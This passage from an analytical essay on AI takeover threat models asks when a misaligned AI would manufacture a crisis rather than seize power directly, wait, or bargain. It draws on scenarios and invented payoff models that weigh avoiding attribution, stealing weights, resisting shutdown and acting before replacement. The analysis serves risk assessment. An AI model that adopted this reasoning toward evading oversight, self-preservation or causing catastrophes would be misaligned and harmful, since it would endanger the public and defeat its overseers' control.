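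No program can check a plan to influence a cabinet in this way, and an AI couldn't retry some of the plan's steps. It couldn't undo a plague, or a war once the first ships had sunk. If the damage spread further than the AI intended and destroyed the power stations it needs, noticing the error wouldn't help. It also couldn't make investigators forget evidence they had found, or fix anything after officials had disconnected it.

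Suppose five of the 40 steps are like this, and the AI is 95% reliable on each. Even if it repairs every error in the other 35 steps, its chance of success can't exceed 0.95⁵, or about 77%. An AI can recover from a single mistake in nearly all of METR's tasks, so a long time horizon is weak evidence about how it would perform on those five steps.

The calculation treats errors as random, but some steps may be too hard for the AI. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A plan containing only steps from the first group would be more likely to succeed than the calculation implies, while a single step from the second group would make it hopeless. The AI would also need to know in advance which group each step belonged to.

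### Replacement before the plan is finished

A plan that takes a year may outlast the model that started it. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a time horizon about twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra in September and had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November.

Developers usually keep a model available after a better one comes out. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and withdrew it from ChatGPT 21 months later, in February 2026. It had tried to do so in August 2025, but brought the model back when users complained. A model's popularity can give it more time. But people stop giving an old model their most important work long before the developer withdraws it, and an AI that wants authority in an emergency needs to be one of the systems officials turn to.

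A model's successor may not share its goal. Developers train new models differently, partly to remove behaviour they disliked in earlier ones, and a successor that discovered the plan might report it. If a plan had to survive three replacements, and each new model had an 80% chance of continuing it, the plan would have about a 51% chance of surviving all three.

A model could try to avoid this problem by stealing its own weights and continuing to run elsewhere, as Sable does, or by influencing how its developer trains the next model. Agents already do some of the training work at OpenAI. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the company's figures, reports that they succeed 29% of the time at building the environments used to train and test models. That rate is for work that people asked for and could inspect.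 Secretly giving a new model a particular long-term goal would be much harder and would add more steps to the plan.

A model that cared only about what happened while it was in use would have no reason to start a plan that its successors had to finish. To carry out the plan, a model would need either to care about what happens after it is replaced or to have enough time to finish before then. The need to finish in time would give a model facing replacement a reason to act early.

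### Would many copies solve the problem?

A developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and the copies could divide the work. They could also keep shared records so that a new copy, or even a new model, could continue where the last one stopped.

Copies of an AI help most with work they can divide among themselves, such as watching the news in fifty countries. They don't shorten a plan in which each step depends on the result of the last. If one step is a government choosing a contractor, for example, a hundred copies would have to wait as long as one would.

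Copies can also check each other's work, which could catch many of the errors in the 40-step plan. But copies of one model tend to have the same weaknesses. If GPT-5 always fails at a certain task, another copy of GPT-5 may miss the error when it reviews the result. A different model might notice it, but might also object to the plan.

Extra agents would not look strange in a busy AI company. By mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at a time, and over 10% were running at least 16. The median researcher's use would have cost about $2,400 a day at OpenAI's public prices. A few secret tasks might go unnoticed among so much activity, but a large project would use so much computing power that somebody would ask what it was for.

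Every copy and every shared record also gives people another chance to discover the plan. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, left tens of thousands of messages behind. If a plan used 100 copies, and each independently had a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that none did would be only 37%. Using ten copies would raise that to 90%, but ten copies could do and check less work. The true figure could be higher or lower, because copies that shared a well-hidden channel might all stay hidden or be exposed together.

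An AI that kept no records would be harder to catch, but each new session would have to work out the plan again from the same goals and view of the situation. That might work for a simple rule, such as making itself useful and waiting, but it is much less likely to work for a plan that depends on remembering which official believes which story.

### Work that nobody can score

Steering a government takes judgement, and METR has only recently begun to test for it. In September, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including one on judging conceptual arguments. The November update included a task in which models had to design new evaluations for METR. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical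 arguments.

Models are improving at this too. Faisal reports that METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. There are too few tasks of this kind to tell how fast models are improving.

Developers can train a model to write better code by running the code and rewarding what works. They can't easily do this for work where success is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm. Success is hard to define for a plan to gain lasting authority, and the AI might not know for years whether it had succeeded.

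METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended its method to areas such as self-driving and general computer use, and found similar rates of growth but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. An AI with a horizon of a week in programming might therefore have a horizon of an hour or a month in politics, where nobody has measured it.

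A misaligned AI would have the same difficulty judging its own abilities. It could test its code before relying on it, but it would have no comparable record of persuading a government over several months. An AI that overestimated itself might start a crisis and then fail to carry out the rest of its plan. The crisis would be a disaster for everyone else even if the AI gained nothing.

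## Could an AI with these abilities gain power in a simpler way?

An AI that could predict a government's decisions, avoid suspicion and keep a plan going for months could use those abilities for many things other than starting a plague or a war. According to the redundancy argument, at least one of them would always serve it better. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI can expect to gain from a manufactured crisis only if it can predict how institutions will respond, prevent attribution and carry out a long plan.
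2. Any AI with these abilities could gain power by a simpler route, such as direct seizure, ordinary use or waiting.
3. The crisis adds risks that the simpler route doesn't have, and its benefits don't make up for them.
4. Manufacturing a crisis is therefore a dominated strategy, in the looser sense based on expected payoffs.

An AI without the three abilities would expect to lose by starting a crisis, so it should leave things as they are, but an AI that has them has a better option than starting one.

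### How much ability does a crisis require?

Premise 1 fits a crisis like Sable's, in which people have to trust the AI for years. It fits less well when the AI only wants to weaken its opponents. U3 has to predict that two governments will fight, and keep its secret until the fighting has done its damage. It doesn't have to predict whom they will trust afterwards, because its weapons and hidden factories let it attack without anyone's trust. An AI without them would gain nothing from the same war.

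An AI could also have these abilities to varying degrees. An AI with a one in four chance of steering a government correctly might still try if its other options were worse. The argument therefore holds only if a simpler route is better at every level of skill, including moderate ones.

An AI's skills may also be very uneven. Kaj_Sotala (2018) argues in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* that an AI can be dangerous without outperforming people at everything. It only needs what he calls crucial capabilities, such as social manipulation, cyberwarfare or biological warfare. An AI that is excellent at persuading officials but poor at running a factory might be better suited to a route that depends on persuasion than to one that depends on force.

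### Direct routes to power

The research organisation Forethought has described how a small group of people could use advanced AI to take over a state. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) sets out four routes that use military AI:

- Flawed command structure: the armed forces deploy autonomous weapons that obey one person, who orders them to carry out a coup.
- Secret loyalties: the weapons pass their security tests but secretly serve somebody outside the chain of command.
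- Hacking: somebody with far better hacking abilities than everyone else takes over some military systems and disables others.
- Secret build-up: somebody uses AI to design and manufacture a private force before anyone notices.

A misaligned AI could use most of these routes to gain power for itself. The first depends on a human commander, whom the AI would have to deceive or persuade. But an AI that helped design the next generation of military systems could make them loyal to its own goals instead of a person's. Forethought also warns that people might seize power in a coup using AI systems that are secretly misaligned, then lose it to those systems.

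None of these routes requires defeating a whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. But all except the secret build-up require a military that already relies on autonomous machines for much of its fighting. All four also require AI far more capable than the systems of 2025.

Carlsmith adds that a hidden AI would need to get computing power, money and labour, and that serious research or manufacturing needs buildings and equipment that people tend to notice. Its hacking would also have to beat the defences of the time, which other AI systems may have helped to build.

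The table compares what the two strategies demand.

| Ability or resource | Manufacturing a crisis | Direct seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting institutions | Several decisions over months, including who gets authority and who keeps it | Mainly who will resist, and how quickly |
| Avoiding attribution | Until people can no longer take the authority back | Until the attack begins |
| Carrying out a long plan | Before, during and after the emergency | Mostly before the attack |
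| Persuasion | The AI must look like the remedy | Little, unless it needs human helpers |
| Weapons, robots and factories | Few, if people supply what it needs | Enough to defeat or deter everyone who resists |
| Surviving open opposition | Only if somebody exposes it | From the first day |
| Keeping power stations and chip factories running | People continue to do this | The AI must do it or force people to |

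Manufacturing a crisis takes more foresight, secrecy and persuasion than seizing power directly, but less force and less independence from people. An AI might therefore be capable of only one of the two. A crisis designed to weaken opponents compares less well with direct seizure, because the AI would also need many of the items in the right-hand column.

### The case for redundancy

The two strategies still require many of the same skills. The AI that secretly brings down a country's payment networks so that it can run the replacement has to enter well-defended computers unnoticed, understand the officials who award the contract and beat its competitors. With those skills, it could probably win an ordinary contract to run the networks without causing an emergency in which people would look for a culprit.

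Unlike an ordinary contract, a serious emergency gives people a reason to investigate, and they might also find older, unrelated misbehaviour by the AI.

Emergencies also lead people to strengthen their defences. Carlsmith expects serious failures to bring product recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans that would seem unthinkable in calmer times. His example is nuclear accidents, which contributed to a large reduction in nuclear power use in countries such as the United States. Such a reaction could harm the AI's prospects even if nobody identified it as the cause of the emergency.

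Manufacturing a crisis would also damage things the AI needs. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2025) applies the economics of predatory governments to a superintelligence that cares nothing for people but wants what they produce. Even if people can't punish or escape it, a patient AI would take only part of their output, because taking too much now leaves less to take later. Economists say such a ruler has an "encompassing interest" in the economy. If an AI can take a fifth of a country's output each year and a crisis halves that output, the AI has to take two fifths of what remains to get the same amount.

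This reasoning applies to Sable because it needs working power stations, chips and technicians. An AI that had replaced all of these would be an exception, but it would have little use for emergency authority from a human government.

### Causing harm and gaining from it

One reply to the redundancy argument is that causing destruction is easier than governing. Kaj_Sotala points out that whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war, "no superhuman smarts needed". He also distinguishes Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world, from a "major strategic advantage", enough to threaten a catastrophe that kills at least ten million people. An AI might reach the lower level long before the higher one, and in the meantime it could start a crisis but not seize power.

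The nuclear example doesn't help an AI much, however, because it concerns somebody who already controls the weapons. An AI in that position could threaten to use them and wouldn't need to stage an emergency. Any other AI would first have to deceive the people in charge or break into their systems.

Causing the crisis is also only one stage of the plan, and the AI gains nothing if the later stages fail. The reply is right that an AI could probably cause a crisis before it could seize power, but that doesn't show the AI could benefit from a crisis that early.

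### Granted and seized authority

People resist a ruler who takes power by force more than one they have appointed. About half of all coup attempts since 1946 have failed to remove the leader. Coup leaders who succeed also tend to lose power sooner than incumbents who unlawfully extended their powers. An AI with a government's permission could use the government's buildings, money and staff, and would have the police on its side.

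This is a good reason to prefer a crisis to direct seizure, but a poor reason to prefer one to ordinary use, which also relies on permission. Kaj_Sotala lists five reasons why people might voluntarily let an AI act freely: profit or competitive pressure, criminal or terrorist aims, ethical beliefs, confidence that it is safe, and desperation. A manufactured crisis mainly creates desperation, and an AI could rely on the other four without hurting anybody.

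Desperation does have advantages for the AI, because it works quickly and can remove checks that would otherwise stay in place. Forethought expects that pandemics, natural disasters and political instability could lead heads of state to deploy AI under emergency powers, with little oversight from legislatures or the public. A company that hires an AI for profit has time to test it first. But people who skip the tests in an emergency can run them afterward, so the AI would have to make itself hard to remove before then.

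### A crisis as preparation for an attack

A crisis can also make direct seizure possible. Three of Forethought's four military routes depend on armed forces having already deployed autonomous weapons, and the report warns that a war, or the threat of one, could lead them to deploy these systems before vetting them properly. An AI that had hidden its own loyalties in those systems would benefit from a war scare even if no war followed.

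One of Forethought's illustrative stories combines the two strategies. A head of state with exclusive access to the best AI wins large election victories, watches the population and takes selected opponents to court. He then carries out a cyberattack on critical infrastructure and blames a foreign power, which gives him an excuse to use emergency powers. The manufactured crisis is one step in a plan that relies mostly on other methods. Such a crisis also suits a president better than an AI, because the law already gives him emergency powers.

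The strength of this reply depends on whether the attack would have worked without the crisis. If it probably would have, the crisis mainly gives people an extra chance to discover the plan, as it does for U3. If it would have failed, direct seizure was not a simpler option for that AI, and a defender of the redundancy argument has to show that the AI could have used a peaceful route or waited.

An AI might be able to gain power just by waiting for others to create the right conditions. Forethought expects military competition to push governments towards autonomous weapons without a scheming AI's help. If two countries are already racing to automate their forces, an AI that started a war to speed this up would take a large risk and save little time.

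### When defences improve

Better defences may make direct seizure harder without making disruption much harder. Suppose that an AI has to control all five of a country's most important security systems to seize power, but can cause an emergency by breaking any one of them. If it has a 50% chance of breaking into each, and the chances are independent, it has about a 3% chance of controlling all five and a 97% chance of breaking at least one. If better security reduces its chance on each system to 20%:

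- its chance of controlling all five falls to 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%
- its chance of breaking at least one falls only to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%

In this example, the security improvements make seizure almost a hundred times less likely but reduce the chance of disruption by less than a third. Many real proposals would have a similarly uneven effect. Forethought recommends buying military AI from several independent providers, auditing it for secret loyalties and making sure that no single person controls enough of it to stage a coup. These measures would do little to stop a plague. But Forethought also recommends using AI to make essential infrastructure more secure, which would make disruption harder too.

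The example makes disruption look too easy, because breaking one system rarely causes an emergency large enough to change who governs. Defences can also improve a great deal. Vitalik Buterin estimates that cleaner indoor air, rapid automatic testing and stronger immune defences could together cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of ten to twenty, enough to stop even measles from spreading. He also expects software security to favour defenders eventually, because developers will be able to use AI to find mistakes before releasing a program.

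He thinks a high chance that such an attack would partly fail could deter an AI that already had a powerful position, even if the attack did a lot of harm. His argument holds only if the leading AI doesn't control everyone's local defences and can't disable them, and if people still want to defend themselves.

Much therefore depends on what governments protect first. If they secure their weapons years before their hospitals and power grids, there could be a period when an AI could cause an emergency but would have no realistic chance of taking over by force. This reply is the hardest of the four to dismiss, although it doesn't rule out the peaceful routes.

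### Authority through ordinary use

People already give AI systems more work because doing so is profitable. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the slowest part of software development at Anthropic. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, produces 2.6 million changes a week to public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, or 4.5% of the total. When checking the work takes longer than doing it, a company has a commercial reason to check less or to give the checking to another AI. A misaligned system that does its job well could benefit by getting more work and less human review.

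Writing code does not give a model authority over Anthropic, which can still reject the code or withdraw the model. But a company can come to depend on an AI without formally giving it power. Kaj_Sotala imagines an AI that officially only advises a corporation. Its advice has never been wrong, and no manager wants to risk their job by ignoring it, so in practice the AI is in charge.

Carlsmith makes a similar point with a thought experiment about genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than people. Scientists keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for solving problems. If a new pandemic began and the chimpanzees could quickly design a vaccine, people would face strong pressure to use them, even if everyone knew the chimpanzees might seize power given the chance. Politicians who refused their help would lose elections to those who accepted it.

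A misaligned AI wouldn't need to manufacture a crisis to create demand for its help. Cancer, climate change, military rivalry and the wish to make money already give people reasons to risk using an AI that can solve such problems. A manufactured crisis would have to increase that demand enough to justify the danger of causing it.

Ordinary use also requires less of the AI. It has to hide its goals but not a crime, and it can stop halfway and keep whatever it has gained. If people find out that it has been exaggerating its test results, they may retrain it or restrict its access, but they will try to destroy every copy if they find out that it started a plague.

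An AI that takes the peaceful route could do everything well and still never gain lasting control. It may have to spend years doing what people want instead of pursuing its own goals. A competitor may be better or cheaper, or the developer may replace the AI with a model that has different goals. People may also notice how dependent they have become and insist on keeping some decisions for themselves.

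### Bargaining instead of fighting

A misaligned AI could also offer people a deal. An AI that is weaker than the rest of the world combined has a practical reason to look for one, since it would probably lose a fight. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, uses a standard model from the study of international relations to explain why a deal can be better for both sides. Two parties want shares of a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, the winner takes everything that survives, but the fighting destroys a fraction d. If p is the AI's chance of winning, it can expect to get:

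p(1 − d)

If each side has an even chance of winning a war that destroys a fifth of the resources, fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original total to each. Any agreement that gives the AI between 0.4 and 0.6 of the total leaves both sides better off than a war. A manufactured crisis also destroys resources, so in principle both sides should prefer some deal to it.

Goldstein nevertheless thinks there is a significant risk of war between people and AI systems of roughly human-level power. The two sides may disagree about who would win, because AI capabilities are hard to measure. People and AI systems also lack many of the shared conventions that limit human wars, such as sparing civilians. And an AI that is quickly becoming more powerful can't convincingly promise to keep today's agreement once it can demand more. He suggests slowing the growth of AI capabilities and giving AI systems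 the right to own property and make contracts, so they have more to lose from a conflict.

Negotiating is also risky for an AI that people still control, because it has to reveal that it wants something they would reject. Its developer could then retrain it or switch it off, and has no obvious way to promise credibly not to. A system that is too weak to bargain safely therefore has the most reason to keep its aims secret.

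Secrecy also weakens the threat of punishment. In the simplest version of Thompson's model, an AI can trade for what it wants or steal it, and trade is better only if people would punish theft. Let S be its payoff from theft that nobody punishes, E its payoff from trade and P its loss from punishment. If people catch and punish the thief with probability q, the AI should prefer trade when:

E > (1 − q)S − qP, or q > (S − E)/(S + P)

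If S is 30, E is 10 and P is 70, trade is better when the chance of punishment is above 20%. A manufactured crisis is like theft that the AI expects to get away with, so whether trade is better depends on how often investigators find the culprit.

A peaceful agreement might not be good for people either. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) shows that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, which for people could be less than they had before AI. In Mohseni's model, θ is the fraction of its productivity that the AI would keep without human labour and infrastructure. People need one share of the world's resources to be as well off as they were before AI, and another to keep that labour and infrastructure going. If the AI doesn't care about people and they can't harm it, trade can leave them better off than before AI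 only if θ is less than 1 minus the larger of those two shares.

Suppose AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands. In the model, people then need only a tenth of the resources to be as well off as before. If they need less than that to maintain labour and infrastructure, trade can protect them only while the AI would lose more than a tenth of its productivity without them. Once the AI is completely independent of people, they would need to be able to destroy more than a tenth of its potential output to keep that protection.

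This supports the redundancy argument for highly capable AIs, though it is not very reassuring. An AI that no longer needed anyone could get almost everything through an agreement that nobody could refuse. Mohseni also cites AI researcher Matthew Barnett's more hopeful view that an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to harm them.

A less capable AI could have the opposite incentive. If a plague made people desperate for a treatment that only one AI could provide, they would accept worse terms from that AI. A crisis could improve the AI's bargaining position, but only if people didn't know the AI had caused it or if they were too weak to retaliate.

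### The weakest premise

Premise 2 is the weakest, because an AI can have an ability without having an opportunity to use it. Even for an AI that is very good at prediction, secrecy and planning, direct seizure would be a poor option if the country's armed forces still relied on human soldiers. Ordinary use would be a poor option if a competitor were winning all the important contracts, and waiting would be one if the AI's developer were about to replace it.

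The other two premises are stronger. Premise 1 overstates what an AI needs if it only wants to do damage, but such an AI needs force instead. Premise 3 is plausible wherever there is a simpler way to gain power, since starting an emergency gives people a new reason to investigate.

A defender of the argument could answer that whatever prevents an AI from gaining power in a simpler way would usually prevent it from gaining power through a crisis too. If officials prefer a competitor's system in normal times, they will probably prefer it in an emergency, and a model that is about to be replaced has little time to manage the aftermath. This is a good answer in most cases, but it fails for an AI that people would reject in normal times and accept in an emergency. For example, a government that usually insists on a year of safety tests might decide that it can't wait.

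## At what level of capability would manufacturing a crisis be the best option?

Manufacturing a crisis, if it is ever the best option, is most likely to be so for an AI of intermediate capability that is running out of time. An AI below that level is too weak to cause a crisis, and one strong enough to take over has little use for one. Time matters because a crisis can get an AI past tests that a government would normally insist on, and an AI with plenty of time may not need that shortcut.

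### Decisive and major strategic advantages

Many accounts of AI takeover assume that a misaligned AI will cooperate until it has a decisive strategic advantage, then turn against people. If it can expect to win completely later, acting sooner only gives people a chance to stop it. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (Sotala, 2019), the book chapter that Kaj_Sotala's blog post summarises, warns against considering only this case, because an AI could cause a catastrophe with a major strategic advantage, which falls short of world domination.

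An AI with a major strategic advantage might not survive using it. If it released a plague that killed the people who ran its power stations, and then shut down when the power failed, it would have had a major strategic advantage but never a decisive one. "Major strategic advantage" describes how much harm an AI could do, whether or not it could gain anything.

The threshold also depends on how well defended everybody else is. An AI's skill in biological warfare might pose a major risk to a world with poor defences against disease and very little risk to a world with good ones.

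Even a failed attempt could lead to something worse. Kaj_Sotala points out that a catastrophe could weaken institutions and make it harder for people to coordinate and plan, so another out-of-control AI project might do more damage. The AI that started the first crisis would gain only if the second AI had similar goals.

### Can an AI afford to wait?

Waiting seems the obvious choice for an AI that can do a lot of damage but can't yet take over, though the AI may lose its chance in the meantime.

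A misaligned AI's developer might retrain or replace it. An AI that wants everyone to drink green tea gains nothing if training turns it into one that wants everyone to drink coffee, however powerful the new version becomes. To illustrate replacement, Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* imagines a company in March 2028 whose model, CoCo-Q, has fully automated software engineering. The safety team is preparing for a stronger model, CoCo-R, and doesn't know whether either model is scheming, or hiding its real aims until it can act on them. Redwood Research argues that an early schemer like CoCo-Q would probably fail if it tried to take over, but should also expect better models to make it obsolete. Its prospects would improve greatly if it could automate all AI research, but by then the model doing that research would probably be CoCo-R.

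Rivals are a third reason not to wait. Kaj_Sotala imagines two AIs that could each gain a decisive strategic advantage if they prepared for long enough. The longer one of them prepares, the more likely the other is to move first. Each should therefore act when its chance of success is highest, even if that chance is small, because it expects the chance to shrink. An AI in this position might only want enough independence to stop a stronger AI from taking over the world.

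In a scenario he calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many organisations build misaligned systems that are not yet very capable. Each system suspects another is ahead of it, so several turn on people despite knowing they will probably lose. People eventually contain them all, but only after catastrophic damage.

One reply is that only the AI's goal has to survive, and a goal can outlast the model that has it. If a developer trains successive models in similar ways, those models may end up with similar goals, and a model that values its successor's takeover as much as its own loses nothing by being replaced. Even a successor that shared only half of its goals might be worth waiting for. If getting everything the AI wants is worth 1, a 90% chance of getting half of it is worth 0.45, compared with 0.08 for an 8% chance of getting all of it.

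Matthew Barnett makes a more general case for patience in the comments on Leong's 2024 forum post about Leonard Dung's paper *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. Like Goldstein, he thinks fighting is wasteful, and he argues that powerful groups usually do better by trading, compromising and acquiring resources legally. He says this is why large countries with different goals are not constantly at war. Wei Dai, another commenter, replies that economists still disagree about why wars happen, so their models aren't a strong reason to expect peace.

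Whether to wait also depends on how quickly the AI's prospects are improving. Suppose its chance of seizing power doubles every six months, or grows about 12% a month. Waiting another month is then worthwhile if the risk of losing everything in that month is below about 11%. If the AI is improving more slowly, or its developer is about to replace it, it does better to act now. Kaj_Sotala's desperate AIs act early because they face high risks and have little prospect of catching up.

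Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when an AI should remove people's ability to shut it down. In his model, the AI receives a reward at every time step while it is running. Let γ be its discount factor, the value it places now on a reward of 1 at the next step. Let p be the chance that people shut it down at each step, and C the one-off cost of confronting them. If each reward is worth 1, confrontation is better when:

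γ/(1 − γ) − C > 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

An AI with a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a 1% chance of being shut down at each step should confront people if doing so loses it less than about 49 steps' worth of reward. With γ at 0.9 and a 10% chance of shutdown, the limit falls to about 3.7 steps. With γ at 0.5, the AI should never confront people, even if its chance of shutdown is 50% at each step, because it discounts future reward too heavily.

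Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds. Under that assumption, delay only adds risk, so the AI should act immediately or never. He acknowledges that the analysis would be more complicated if the AI could improve its chances by waiting.

His formula can be adjusted for an AI that might fail. If failure is worth nothing to the AI and confrontation has no other downside, the AI in his first example needs about a 51% chance of success to make confrontation worthwhile. If the risk of shutdown rises from 1% to 10% per step, the AI needs only about a 9% chance. An AI that expects to be shut down soon should therefore accept a much lower chance of success.

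### What the AI stands to gain or lose

Carlsmith divides an AI's incentives to attempt a takeover into five parts:

- how satisfied it would be with the best option that doesn't involve taking over
- how much it would value the world it controlled if it succeeded
- how strongly it objects to what it would have to do along the way
- how likely it is to succeed
- how much it would dislike failing.

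If success is almost certain, the AI can ignore the last part, and even a slight preference for more power may be enough. Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments about AI takeover depend heavily on this assumption. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI whose goal is to make a single paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. This makes sense only if taking over has almost no downside. If the attempt had a 1% chance of destroying both the AI and its paperclip, the AI would do better to leave things as they were.

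All five parts matter for an AI with moderate abilities. A manufactured crisis also affects the second part, because an AI that wrecks an economy to gain control of it will control something less valuable.

### A model with invented numbers

The following model compares a manufactured crisis with the alternatives. The numbers are invented, so the results show what the comparison depends on, not how likely a real AI is to start a crisis. Lasting control is worth 1 to the AI. It gets 0 if people trace the crisis to it, or if it loses its goals or its position before it can take over. The model uses five probabilities:

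- a: the AI manages to cause a large enough crisis
- u: people don't trace its plan back to it
- r: the response favours the AI
- k: the AI turns what it gains into lasting control
- s: the AI survives, with its goals intact, until it could seize power directly with a 90% chance of success.

An AI that waits can expect:

0.9s

An AI that manufactures a crisis can expect:

u·a·r·k + u(1 − a·r·k)·0.9s

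The first term covers the case in which the plan works, and the second covers the case in which it fails but nobody traces it to the AI, so the AI can go back to waiting.

The table gives the values for three levels of capability.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes the crisis (a) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Avoids being traced (u) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Response favours it (r) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
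| Gain becomes lasting control (k) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Direct seizure succeeds now | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.9 |

The values of u and r are especially uncertain. The AI incidents of 2026 involved agents that mostly weren't trying to mislead investigators, and nobody has seen how a government responds to a disaster that only an AI can end.

### The middle level

At the middle level of capability, a crisis that nobody traces to the AI has a 16% chance of producing lasting control (0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5). The chance of being traced reduces this to about 11%. Seizing power directly and immediately has an 8% chance of success, so the AI's choice is between manufacturing a crisis and waiting.

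The table shows what each option is worth for different values of s. The last column is for an AI that exploits a natural crisis if one occurs and otherwise waits. The figures in that column assume that a suitable crisis has a 50% chance of occurring in time and that exploiting it carries no risk.

| Chance of surviving with goals intact (s) | Wait | Manufacture a crisis | Exploit a natural crisis |
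|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.83 |

Manufacturing a crisis beats waiting only if s is below about 0.30. If the AI had a 10% chance each month of being retrained, replaced or overtaken, s would fall below that figure after a year of waiting. If the monthly chance were 5%, it would take two years.

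The possibility of a natural crisis narrows the range much further. Once s exceeds about 0.04, exploiting a natural crisis is better than manufacturing one, because the AI gets a similar opportunity without the risk of being traced.

But a 50% chance of a suitable natural crisis is generous, particularly for an AI that expects to be replaced within months. If the chance is 5%, manufacturing a crisis is better until s reaches about 0.28. The comparison also assumes that an AI whose manufactured crisis fails can't exploit a natural one later. If it could, with the original 50% chance, manufacturing would be better until s reached about 0.21, although a second crisis that helped the same AI would look suspicious.

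In this model, the redundancy argument does not hold at every level of capability. A moderately capable AI with little time left and no natural crisis expected does best by manufacturing one, though it would still probably fail to take over. If s is zero, it causes a crisis 80% of the time and gains lasting control 11% of the time, so there are about seven crises for every success. People would have much more to fear from the crises than from the AI's chance of taking over.

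The range also depends on how much the AI values being replaced. In the model, replacement is worth nothing, but given Carlsmith's first incentive, an AI might find a peaceful ending fairly satisfactory. Its developer might keep it available to users, or its successor might share some of its goals. If replacement is worth 0.1, manufacturing a crisis beats waiting only if s is below about 0.21. If replacement is worth more than about 0.27, waiting is always better, however little time the AI has. So even a poorly aligned AI could reject the strategy if it were content enough with being replaced.

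### Agent-4's ten per cent chance

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variation on *AI 2027*, describes AIs in roughly this position. The American president orders the shutdown of a misaligned model called Agent-4, but it has already escaped. It publishes its own weights and offers to help governments that fear American dominance. More than a dozen countries begin using it.

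Agent-4 then creates demand for its services by secretly helping hackers, terrorists and other criminals. Governments that hand their policing and cyber defence over to it see crime fall sharply. Agent-4 also gains control of military systems, together with Deep-2, a misaligned Chinese model.

The two AIs estimate that they have a 10% chance of taking over, which depends largely on turning people against each other. They could gather more resources by waiting, but the United States has far more computing power and is using it to improve a rival model, Elara-3, so they would soon fall behind. They decide to push for a wider war. An Iranian drone swarm attacks an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, but the United States responds with restraint. The AIs conclude that the conflict probably won't become large enough, so they negotiate instead and end up with three quarters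 of the resources in space.

The story supports the idea that a deadline could make a poor gamble attractive, though its author chose the deadline. It also shows how an AI could survive being exposed. Elara-3 and American leaders know that Agent-4 and Deep-2 are behind much of the tension, but the two AIs have enough weapons to bargain with. If an AI at the middle level could expect a deal worth 0.2 after people traced a crisis to it, manufacturing one would be better than waiting whenever s was below about 0.46, up from 0.30 without the deal.

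Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped shape the scenario, thought the upheaval and the treaty that follows it came "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". He still took them seriously because similar things often happen in the project's tabletop exercises.

### The low and high levels

At the low level, waiting is better unless s is below about 0.003. Even an AI with no future would gain lasting control from a manufactured crisis less than 0.2% of the time. But it would cause a crisis 30% of the time, so a weak AI with nothing to lose could still do great harm. Almost any value that such an AI placed on a peaceful ending would outweigh such a small chance of control.

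At the high level, the AI can already seize power with a 90% chance of success, so it doesn't need to wait and s is 1. Manufacturing a crisis first is worth about 0.86, so seizing power directly is better.

That order reverses once u exceeds about 0.945, because an AI whose crisis isn't traced to it can still seize power directly if the crisis doesn't bring it lasting control. An AI that was almost sure nobody would identify it would therefore do better to try the crisis first.

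This result assumes that a failed crisis leaves the AI's chance of seizing power unchanged, which is doubtful because people who have just lived through an emergency will probably have improved their security. If a failed crisis reduced that chance from 90% to 80%, the AI would need a 99.4% chance of avoiding detection to make the crisis worthwhile. If it reduced the chance to below about 79%, direct seizure would be better even if nobody could trace the crisis. So a very capable AI would have a reason to manufacture a crisis only if it could hide its role almost perfectly and the emergency did little to put people on their guard. A crisis that weakened the AI's opponents, like U3's war, could instead increase its chance of seizing power.

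Concealment matters at the middle level too. If u rises from 0.7 to 0.9, manufacturing a crisis beats waiting whenever s is below about 0.66. If u falls to 0.5, s has to be below about 0.15. If u is above about 0.98, manufacturing a crisis beats waiting even if the AI is certain to survive until it can seize power.

### Faster progress

The faster AI capabilities improve, the less time the most capable systems will spend at the middle level. Suppose this level covers two doublings of the time horizon. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the leading systems would pass through it in about seven months. That might be too short to prepare and cause a crisis, then secure lasting control.

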